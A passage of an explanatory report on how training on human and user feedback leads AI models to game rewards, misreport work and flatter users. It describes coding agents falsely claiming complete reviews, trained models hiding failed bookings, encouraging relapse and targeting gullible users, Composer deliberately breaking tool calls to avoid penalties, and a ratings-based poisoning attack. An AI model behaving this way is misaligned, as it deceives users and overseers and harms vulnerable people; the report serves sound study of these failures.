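Agents skipped at least one file in 68% of reviews. In 80% of these incomplete reviews, the report was misleading, either claiming full coverage or not mentioning the skipped files. This rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, but they had warned their users, while a user who reads a false claim of full coverage has no reason to check again.

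These percentages come from long, tedious tasks. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks that way because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They used only five collections, and the rates for everyday programming could be much lower.

In a second experiment with six of the models, they required agents to share the work with helper agents. The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that came with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%. Users would have received fewer misleading reports, about 183 instead of 276. The work improved while the remaining failures became harder to notice, as in the invented example at the start of this section.

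### Did training reward the overstatement?

None of these studies of coding agents varied the reward, so none can show what caused the behaviour. Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations. A grader who sees only the final report may score a confident claim of completion above an honest admission of a gap, so that training rewards overstatement. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been easy enough that the model always did what it reported. The reward would then have been accurate on every training task, but the model would never have learned to distinguish doing the work from reporting it. On longer tasks, it would report work as done even when it was not. Only the first explanation, flawed grading, would make this reward hacking in the sense used here.

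OpenAI has given some support to that explanation. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company attributed the o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders rewarding attempts that looked successful. They do not say whether those graders were people or programs. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released later, still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

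Ryan Greenblatt reaches a similar view in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, based on his daily use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large, loosely specified tasks, the models tended to skip the parts where failure would be most obvious, then list their achievements at length. Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded this on tasks that are hard to check. When he asked directly whether they had completed the instructions, they typically said at once that they had not, though they had left this out of their reports. Greenblatt acknowledges that his tasks were unusually hard and that his account of the cause is a guess.

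An AI grader can produce the same problem without human feedback. Yang and colleagues report that Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what a computer would return when an agent uses it, learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions. This raised its scores from an AI judge but did not make the predictions more accurate.

There is also evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it thinks the grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) trained models on invented documents to give them opposite beliefs about what graders prefer, then measured how far their behaviour diverged. On some coding and alignment tasks, the divergence grew over the course of o3's reinforcement learning. The versions tested came from a run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, so the released model may have behaved differently.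 A model that adjusts to what it thinks the grader wants may stop doing honest work when the grader doesn't check carefully.

OpenAI's newer models appear to overstate their work less in some settings. In simulated ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5, but it still listed overclaiming among GPT-5.6 Sol's faults in coding. In one internal case, the model edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, when the script had only been given the expected answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. It attributes the improvements partly to changes in grading during reinforcement learning, but does not say how much these contributed or how many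 of the flags concerned false reports.

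## What do experiments show when users' own ratings become the reward?

Unlike annotators, users rate answers that affect their own lives, so they may hope for a particular answer. Someone struggling to quit smoking may welcome being told that one cigarette won't hurt, while an annotator reading the same conversation would probably give that answer a low rating.

Users can also see less of what the model did. To book a restaurant, an assistant makes a tool call, which is a request to another program, and gets a reply that the user usually can't see. The user reads only the assistant's account of the exchange. If that account is false, the user may not find out until they arrive at the restaurant, long after rating the conversation.

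Few users rate anything. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied Meta's AI assistant, where people can react to a message with a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages got one, often at the end of a friendly conversation. A reward based on hearts therefore reflects a small and unusual set of messages.

Finally, the model may have information about the person grading it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer. Training can then favour only answers that appeal to annotators in general. But a user's messages, or the notes an assistant stores about them, can reveal what that user likes to hear, so training can favour different answers for different people. Annotators also reveal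 something about themselves when they chat with the model directly.

### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested what a model learns from such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training, and had it talk with simulated users. Another language model took the user's point of view and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. They trained the model on these labels, then repeated the process with the updated model.

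The training method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), suits real products because it doesn't need two answers to the same prompt. The researchers repeated the training loop until the ratings stopped rising. They had about 130,000 opening situations and never used one twice in the same run, so the model could not succeed by memorising replies.

For each of the four experimental settings, the table gives the average rating out of 10 when every user could be won over by harmful or deceptive replies.

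| Setting | What the user brought | What the model learned | Rating before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | An urge to do something harmful, such as gambling or violence | To encourage it | 4.3 → 8.6 |
| Booking | A request for a ticket, room or table, with a booking tool that always failed | To hide the failure | 2.9 → 8.3 |
| Advice on actions | Doubts about whether to do something harmful | To play down the risks | 8.4 → 9.5 |
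| Politics | A question that hinted at the user's views | To agree, however extreme the views | 6.8 → 9.6 |

In the therapy-talk setting, a chef in recovery asked whether to take a little heroin before a food critic's visit, and the trained model called it a great idea. In the advice setting, a simulated transplant patient was unsure about skipping a dose of the medicine that prevents organ rejection, and the model suggested taking a break. The patient skipped the dose, reported feeling wonderful and kept chatting. The researchers had designed the advice setting so that harmful choices felt good at first, which could raise the ratings for the rest of the conversation.

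These results are better evidence about what causes harmful behaviour than most studies of released models, because the researchers controlled the reward and could compare the model before and after training. The starting model had behaved well except in some of its advice on actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

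Some of the learned behavior carried over to other settings. A model trained only to give advice on actions also falsely confirmed bookings, and its average booking rating rose from 2.9 to 7.7. Training on politics had no such effect.

### From a failed booking to a false confirmation

One simulated user wanted to celebrate an anniversary at a rooftop restaurant called Skyline Vista. The user gave a date, a time and the number of guests when asked, and the model sent the request to the booking tool. The tool returned an error message that the user could not see. It contained a notice that the reservation system was down and an instruction to the model not to provide false information.

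A reply that admits the error tends to get a low rating, because the user wanted a table. Some of the model's replies gloss over the problem. These get better ratings, so they are more likely to be among the thumbs-up examples. The next version of the model produces more of them, including some that are more misleading, and the ones users like most are again rewarded. After training, the model told the user that it had "successfully booked a table" for two.

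The model also learned two less direct ways to avoid admitting the error. It sometimes questioned whether the user really wanted to go, and sometimes kept asking for details as if the tool had never responded.

### Why training singles out a few users

Not everyone would reward encouragement to take heroin, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of gameable and other users. They call a user gameable if harmful or deceptive replies can lead that user to give positive feedback. The model saw a short stored profile of each user. Profiles of gameable users suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the others described people who made their own decisions.

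Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to behave harmfully toward them while treating the rest well. The researchers showed this with two profiles of a restaurant owner named Mateo, who had shouted at his staff and wife and wanted to stop. The profiles differed only in the character traits they listed. The model offered to help the independent Mateo find the causes of his anger, but it told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were to blame and that he should yell at them more often.

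The average ratings show why this strategy wins. The last column is a weighted average for a population in which 2% of users are gameable.

| Model | Gameable users | Other users | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Trained only on gameable users | 8.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

If a model can tell groups of users apart, it can get the best ratings by giving each group what that group likes. A model that encouraged everyone's worst urges would get terrible ratings.

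Targeting raised gameable users' ratings by 2.2 points, but they are so few that this adds only about 0.04 points to the overall average. A model can still learn to target them because the reweighting formula applies to each prompt separately. In the ideal solution, the best reply to gullible Mateo depends only on how he would rate it, however rare users like him are. A real training run also needs enough examples to learn from. In an online summary, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers therefore argue that the number of gameable users matters more than their share. If only 0.01% of a product's ten million rated conversations came from gameable users, that would still be 1,000 conversations.

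Targeting gameable users requires a strong clue about who they are. Based on the ratings in the table, a harmful reply earns a higher expected rating than the original model's reply only if the chance that the user is gameable is above roughly 55%. When 2% of users are gameable, a clue would have to be about 60 times as common among them as among other users to raise the chance to 55%. A profile saying that someone treats the chatbot's advice as infallible might be strong enough, but one ambiguous message probably isn't.

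In follow-up experiments, Williams and colleagues removed the obvious clues but made half of the users gameable, so the model could learn to target them from much weaker evidence. When gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to target the gameable users even faster than when their profiles described them as gullible. When the opening messages differed only subtly or not at all, the model could use the user's next message to tell the groups apart, but it made more mistakes. About 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, as were 20% of those with other users.

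The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although its training had never included written reasoning. In one test, the prompt said that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user, and the model concluded that the doctors were wrong. These are selected examples, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so they do not establish that the model intended to manipulate users.

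### Why safety data and an AI judge did not fix it

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety data to every round of training. Even when it made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour fell only slightly, though the models often scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. This fits the explanation above, since safety data discourages harmful replies to other prompts, but harmful replies to gameable users still get the best ratings.

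They then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations chosen for training and remove the harmful ones. They tried several versions of this judge, including one with written principles and one that scored harm on a five-point scale. They also tried using the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version clearly worked best.

In therapy talk and politics, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, yet the model still became harmful. Among the borderline conversations that the judge let through, those that indulged the user a little more got higher ratings. The model learned from this difference and became much more indulgent than those conversations. By the end of training in therapy talk, the judge was rejecting almost every conversation. Removing harmful examples may therefore not be enough, because users who consistently prefer the slightly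 worse of two acceptable answers can also push a model towards harm.

In the booking task, the judge stopped the false confirmations but missed a subtler tactic. One simulated user wanted a film festival pass but worried that reading subtitles would be tiring. The original model told the user there was a technical problem. After ordinary training, the model invented the dates and price of a pass. After training with the judge, it agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first, without mentioning the error. The judge missed this even though the researchers had told it that users could not see the tool's replies and that hiding errors was deceptive.

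Talking a user out of booking a restaurant is arguably worse for the developer than falsely claiming to have made the reservation. The user will complain if they arrive and find no reservation, but may never learn that anything went wrong if they were persuaded not to book.

### How realistic was the experiment?

The simulation was built to be exploitable. The booking tool failed every time, harmful choices in the advice setting always felt good at first, and language models supplied the ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of these conditions were unrealistic, and that only experiments in real products could show how often such behaviour occurs. They did not run those experiments because repeatedly releasing these models to real people would have been costly and ethically difficult.

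Their main reply is that the targeting result needs only a small minority of users to reward harmful answers as the simulated ones do. Real people may do so because they enjoy validation, give a rating before the harm appears, can't see the model's actions, or want to make the model behave badly.

Some evidence supports the first of these. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of sycophancy in ChatGPT and classed about 10% as positive. People who post about a chatbot may not be typical of its users, and enjoying warm praise is very different from approving of advice to relapse. The figure makes it plausible that a minority would reward flattery, but it does not show that anyone would reward the most harmful replies.

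Of these results, the booking one depends least on users being unusual, because very few users can see what the booking tool returns to the model. It may still overstate the problem for a real product, where most bookings succeed and angry customers complain.

The researchers also argue that better training methods would make manipulation more effective, since theirs found high-rated replies only by chance. Their results from training on conversations of up to ten turns don't yet support this. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour was not much more common than with one or two turns.

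### What happened with real users

Meta has since tested rewards based on real users' reactions. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which messages would get a heart, then combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They gave the heart reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and tested the three resulting models on at least a million live prompts each.

The highest weight increased hearts by 28%, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. The model became more cheerful, but it also began to say goodbye too often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and when one user typed gibberish, the model said goodbye repeatedly. In the training data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart. The model also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%, compared with 4% at the lower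 weight, and its safety score also fell.

Real users gave the model more hearts, so it had not simply exploited errors in the reward model, but other measures of quality fell. The harm was far milder than in the simulations, and the experiment was not designed to show whether the model treated susceptible users differently.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team decided against using predicted thumbs-up reactions directly as a reward for reinforcement learning. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often gave one to the final answer, so the prediction favoured long answers over useful questions. Users also tended to react at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries and flattery are common. The team now uses these predictions only to help choose example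 answers for supervised fine-tuning.

Training also produced a bad habit that did not come from the reward. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, yet the chat model's average number of emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. They attribute this to the chat model copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

### Users who rate answers to change the model

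The users described so far rated answers by how much they liked them, but others may vote strategically to change how the model answers everyone, which researchers call feedback poisoning. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an early precedent, although it involved users' messages rather than their ratings. Microsoft shut Tay down after 16 hours because interactions with trolls had led it to post offensive tweets (*Large Language Models as Search Engines*, 2025).

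Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether one ordinary user could poison a model through ratings alone. The attacker could only write prompts and vote on the model's answers. In one experiment, the attacker supplied 200 of 2,000 training examples and voted for false claims about an invented animal. The model's rate of choosing the false claim on multiple-choice questions rose from 5% to as much as 65%. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the attack.

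Adding honest ratings did little to dilute the effect. In an experiment with false financial news, the attack still succeeded 73% of the time when there were 100 ordinary examples for every poisoned one, compared with a baseline of 34% before any poisoning. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned ratings all push the model in the same direction, while most honest ratings concern other subjects and don't counteract them. A developer therefore can't rely on a large honest majority to cancel out a small coordinated group.

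The attack was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers instead of choosing between two. Even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of its answers contained the false content. Insecure programming habits were easier to teach, and appeared in 60% of the programs the model wrote after an attack with 200 poisoned examples. The researchers think it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to overwrite what it knows. The attack had a much smaller effect with direct preference optimisation than with KTO. The main experiments used an open model with 7 billion parameters, and commercial developers may have safeguards that the researchers could not test.

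## What has gone wrong in products already in use?

When a released model misbehaves, usually only its developer can check whether a reward was responsible. OpenAI and the makers of Cursor have published accounts of three such cases: an update to GPT-4o that led ChatGPT to flatter users, two evasive habits in the coding agent Composer, and a growing tendency for OpenAI's models to mention goblins. The companies chose what to disclose, and outsiders can't rerun the training, but the accounts include details about the rewards that outside tests couldn't reveal.

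### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up reward

In late April 2025, ChatGPT became much more flattering. Willison (2025) cites a Reddit user's report that ChatGPT had called a business selling literal "shit on a stick" genius and recommended investing $30,000 in it. OpenAI found that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. It monitored early usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, because this was the quickest way to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

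The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, stored information about users and more recent data. One change added an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the clicks probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and said each change had looked beneficial on its own.

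A small calculation shows how changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. OpenAI has not published how it weighted its reward signals, so these numbers are invented. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than an honest one on the main signal and one point higher on users' clicks, and the training reward is a weighted average of the two scores. Suppose also that the model flatters 40% of the time before training, and that β = 5 in the reweighting formula.

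| Weight on the main signal | Reward for flattery compared with honesty | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.6 | 3% |
| 60% | −0.2 | 20% |
| 40% | +0.2 | 64% |

Lowering the weight from 80% to 60% still leaves flattery rarer than it was before training, so a developer who tested only that change might see little to worry about. But a second change of the same size makes flattery the most common kind of answer.

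OpenAI had given a simpler explanation a few days earlier. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used this feedback. OpenAI has given no results for a version of the update trained without user approval in the reward, which would show how much user approval contributed. We know that the model became more sycophantic after OpenAI added user approval, but not that user approval was the main cause.

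### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI tested the update before release, and most of the results were good. Its offline tests, which run a model on prepared sets of prompts, covered areas such as maths, coding and personality. None of the tests used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of the release process.

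OpenAI also ran its usual A/B test, comparing the new version with the old among a small number of users, who seemed to like the update. But this test was a poor check on the new reward, because both relied on users' approval. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of accuracy would do well on both.

The clearest warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch. Some said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had not explicitly made it part of this hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' subjective impressions and the good numbers. It launched the model because users had responded well, and later described this as the wrong call.

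The wider public's response was less favourable. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that GPT-4o was "too sycophantic and annoying". The people in the A/B test may still have been typical users, since someone may enjoy a single compliment and click thumbs-up, then stop believing the compliments after noticing that every idea gets one. ChatGPT also had 500 million weekly users, so even if only one in 100,000 complained publicly, that would be 5,000 people.

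After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It continued to learn from users' reactions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company continuously trained the router, which chooses the model that answers each message, on signals including how often people switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. Choosing a model from these signals is less direct than rewarding the answers themselves, but it still gives users' approval some influence over what they read.

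TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported that some users found ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever, although the journalist's own five tests suggested otherwise. In October 2026, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reported that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on getting ChatGPT to contradict users when they were wrong.

### Composer's broken tool calls and needless questions

OpenAI took about four days to start withdrawing its update. In that time, Cursor's five-hour cycle could produce up to 19 versions of Composer, each trained on billions of tokens of real use. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, this training made the agent's edits stay in the codebase 2.28% more often and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues also reported that Composer had learned to exploit the reward in two ways.

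Cursor's Composer model reads files and runs commands through tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call, and Composer began producing invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. This let it avoid the negative reward it would have received for a failed attempt.

Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a real attempt averages −0.4, so training makes real attempts less likely. Broken calls never appear in the training data, so training never penalizes them, and their share grows as real attempts become less common. On a task with a 70% chance of success, a real attempt averages +0.4 and the effect reverses. This would make broken calls more common only on tasks that Composer usually fails, which is the pattern Cursor reported. Jackson and colleagues write that the model "figured out"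 the trick and broke the calls deliberately, but the same pattern would arise without any intention.

Cursor fixed this by including broken tool calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1 in the calculation above, an attempt with even a 30% chance of success is better than a broken call.

The second exploit looked more like good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written, so it learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so penalising questions would not have been a good solution. But because of a quirk in the reward, which Jackson and colleagues do not explain, the incentive to avoid editing never reversed.

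The reward for Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, avoids this problem because a suggestion that users are likely enough to accept scores higher than showing nothing. Composer's reward had no similar incentive, and its rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise it.

### Do live users make reward hacking harder to get away with?

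Jackson and colleagues argue that training on live use makes reward hacking a greater risk but also harder to hide. If a model cheats on a simulated task, its score goes up and there may be nothing to reveal the problem. Real users need to get work done and complain when the model fails, which effectively turns each attempted exploit into a bug report.

Cursor's simulated tasks, in which Composer 2.5 had to rebuild deleted features, support the first part of this argument. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the model found a leftover cache in one task and worked out its format to recover a deleted function's signature. In another, it converted compiled Java code back into readable form to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Neither shortcut would have lowered its test score, and there was no user to object. Cursor found both shortcuts with monitoring tools that use AI agents.

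Training on real programmers' projects may also remove one trigger for reward hacking, because the model has no fake environment to recognise. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, said that a model behaves differently when it recognises a fake environment and starts trying tricks to get a better reward. Cassano was giving his impression on a podcast, not reporting a controlled comparison.

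The second part of the argument depends on users noticing the failure. Monitoring revealed the needless questions, but Jackson and colleagues do not say how Cursor discovered the broken tool calls. A programmer who gets one clarifying question may not know whether it was necessary, and can't see that Composer is asking more questions across the product.

Frequent releases can also hide a gradual change. Suppose each new version made edits 1% less often than the one before. Comparing each version with the previous one would barely show the difference, but after 19 versions the agent would be making 17% fewer edits. To see the decline, Cursor would have to compare new versions with much older ones or plot the rate over time.

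Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is correct, but Composer's reward did not meet this condition, which is why its two exploits arose. Live feedback works best against failures that users can see, such as a crash. An edit with a security flaw that nobody notices may stay in the codebase for months, and if lasting edits are rewarded, it would earn a reward.

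### A personality that filled other models with goblins

OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and users soon complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. While OpenAI was investigating the model's verbal habits, a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to check for those words too. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem alarming, and OpenAI did not trace the cause until a larger increase appeared with GPT-5.4 the following year. OpenAI described the episode that April in *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

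One of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT was called Nerdy. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average non-Nerdy response. Some of this difference could have come from the Nerdy system prompt, which told the model to be playful and acknowledge the strangeness of the world.

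To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to compare answers to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. Differences in subject matter can't explain this preference, because the tasks were the same. OpenAI does not say how much higher the scores were.

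OpenAI applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality. But as creature words became more common there, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt, though from a much lower starting point. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy personality to the model's other answers.

The habit could also spread to later models, because developers often use a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Many examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI also found other unusual creature words in the data, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A model that imitates these examples uses the words more often, and if developers reuse its answers, the next model's examples contain even more of them.

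GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality as an option, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have been part of that model's training. The increase therefore does not show that the fine-tuning data alone was responsible.

Human approval may encourage flattery and invented citations indirectly, through fine-tuning examples that other models wrote, but this has not been settled. OpenAI's account of the goblins makes it plausible that a rewarded habit can reach a later product through fine-tuning data, although it does not show that flattery or invented citations spread this way. Goblins are easier to trace than either of these because the word is rare in most conversations.

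The case also does not show that people liked the goblins. OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward came from human ratings, a reward model trained on them, or an AI grader with written instructions, so the case may have nothing to do with human feedback. It is still good evidence that a flawed reward can affect behaviour far outside the setting where a developer applies it.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered out training data containing them. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's staff noticed its frequent mentions of goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex. OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt to suppress them. It also published a command that lets users who want the goblins back start Codex without the instruction.

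### How the three cases compare

Composer appears twice in the table because its two exploits had different causes.

| Case | Signal | What the model did | Discovery | Repair | Role of human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, added to other rewards | Flattered users and validated harmful impulses | Usage and feedback after release | New system prompt, then a return to the old version | Probably one of several causes |
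| Composer: broken tool calls | Users' reactions, with invalid calls left out | Broke tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail | Not stated | Counted broken calls as negative examples | Supplied the reward, but the flaw was in the data processing |
| Composer: needless questions | A reward based partly on edits | Asked questions instead of making risky edits | Monitoring of how often it edited | Changed the reward | Supplied the reward, but the flaw was in the reward formula |
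| Goblins | A reward for a playful personality | Overused creature words, even in other settings | Complaints and staff reports, then an audit of rewards | Removed the reward and the personality, and filtered the data | Not stated |

GPT-4o is the only one of these cases in which people's approval of bad answers is a likely cause. It was also the hardest to fix at the source. Nobody had approved Composer's broken tool calls, so Cursor could correct the reward without overruling its users. The thumbs-up clicks on GPT-4o's answers, however, may have accurately recorded what users liked. Better data processing would not have helped, and OpenAI had to reconsider how much weight to give those preferences.

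### Other cases at OpenAI, xAI and GitHub

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and describe it as a new form of reward hacking. Using an AI grader on samples of real ChatGPT conversations, they found it in 11.0 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 of every 100,000 from GPT-5.4 (about one in 2,800). They had predicted a rate of only 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 by having it continue old conversations. The prediction was too low mainly because their simulation did not reproduce the product closely enough.

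OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) calls the behaviour "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests the model might have gained by not having to cite sources. But OpenAI has not described the reward, so we can't tell whether human graders, an AI grader or an automatic check encouraged the behaviour.

In the same conversations, the models sometimes asked for confirmation or clarification they did not need instead of completing the task. The researchers call this "confirmation hacking", and it is similar to Composer's needless questions. Its rate fell from 45.0 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2 to 17.6 for GPT-5.4, while the rate of false statements about tools and their results rose from 65.0 to 206.8. The samples exclude business accounts, Codex and conversations with attached files, so the rates may differ in those settings.

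These categories are narrow, and broader measures give higher figures. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of real traffic, significantly less often than GPT-5.1. OpenAI counted reward hacking as one kind of deception, along with faults such as invented citations and overconfident answers, but did not report a separate rate for it.

xAI's Grok 4.1 has more in common with the GPT-4o update. For two weeks in November 2025, xAI quietly gave preliminary versions to a growing share of its users and ran blind comparisons against the model then in use. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), people preferred the new model 64.78% of the time. But xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) also reports more sycophancy, measured with questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The rate was 7% for Grok 4, compared with 19% for Grok 4.1 when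 it reasoned before answering and 23% when it answered directly.

xAI trained Grok 4.1 with human feedback, automatic checks and AI graders. It used advanced reasoning models as reward models for qualities such as style and personality. It also trained the model to be less sycophantic and says that this worked, but does not give the rate without that training or explain why the final rate was higher than Grok 4's. Users may have preferred Grok 4.1 for other reasons, since xAI also reports a more coherent personality and fewer factual errors. The case shows that a model can win a preference test while becoming more sycophantic, but not that one caused the other. Unlike OpenAI in April, xAI published a sycophancy score on the day it announced the model, so the higher rate was not a surprise discovered after release.

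GitHub encountered reward hacking while training a model that completes code in its Copilot assistant. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes an early version that had learned to write longer completions by adding too many comments, the explanatory notes programmers leave in code. GitHub then penalised unnecessary comments. GitHub does not say whether the reward came from programmers' reactions or from automatic grading.

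GitHub earlier optimised Copilot for the share of suggestions that users accept, and found that focusing too much on this measure could favour many short, simple suggestions. Suppose users accept a 5-character suggestion 60% of the time and a 100-character one 30% of the time. The short suggestion scores higher, but adds an average of only 3 characters to the program, while the long one adds 30. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters remain in the final code. This measure favours the longer suggestion, though it would also count a long, unnecessary comment if the user didn't delete it.

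## How are users harmed?

Flattery may lead users to make worse decisions, invented sources misinform users who rely on them, and users can't correct errors they can't see. Most research on these harms starts with a chatbot that already behaves badly and measures its effect on people, so it can show that flattery is harmful but not that training on human feedback caused it.

### What flattery does to people's judgment

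*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Two of the experiments used disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In one dispute, a man tells relatives at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. The forum had decided the poster was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants imagined being the poster and read a reply that either approved of what they had done or criticised it.

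In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, and told both to be polite and empathetic. The table shows the difference in average ratings between people who received approval and people who received criticism.

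| Rating | First imagined experiment | Second imagined experiment | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, which come closest to ordinary use. Even there, a single conversation shifted people's ratings of how right they felt by about one point on a seven-point scale. In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote a message to the other person. About 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval.

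Participants rated the approving replies 9–15% higher in quality and trusted the chatbot more. In the live chat, they were also 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. In the second imagined-scenario experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. Participants trusted the supposed human more than the AI, but the approving reply changed their judgment about equally in both cases. Knowing that a reply comes from an AI, and trusting it less, therefore gives little protection against this effect.

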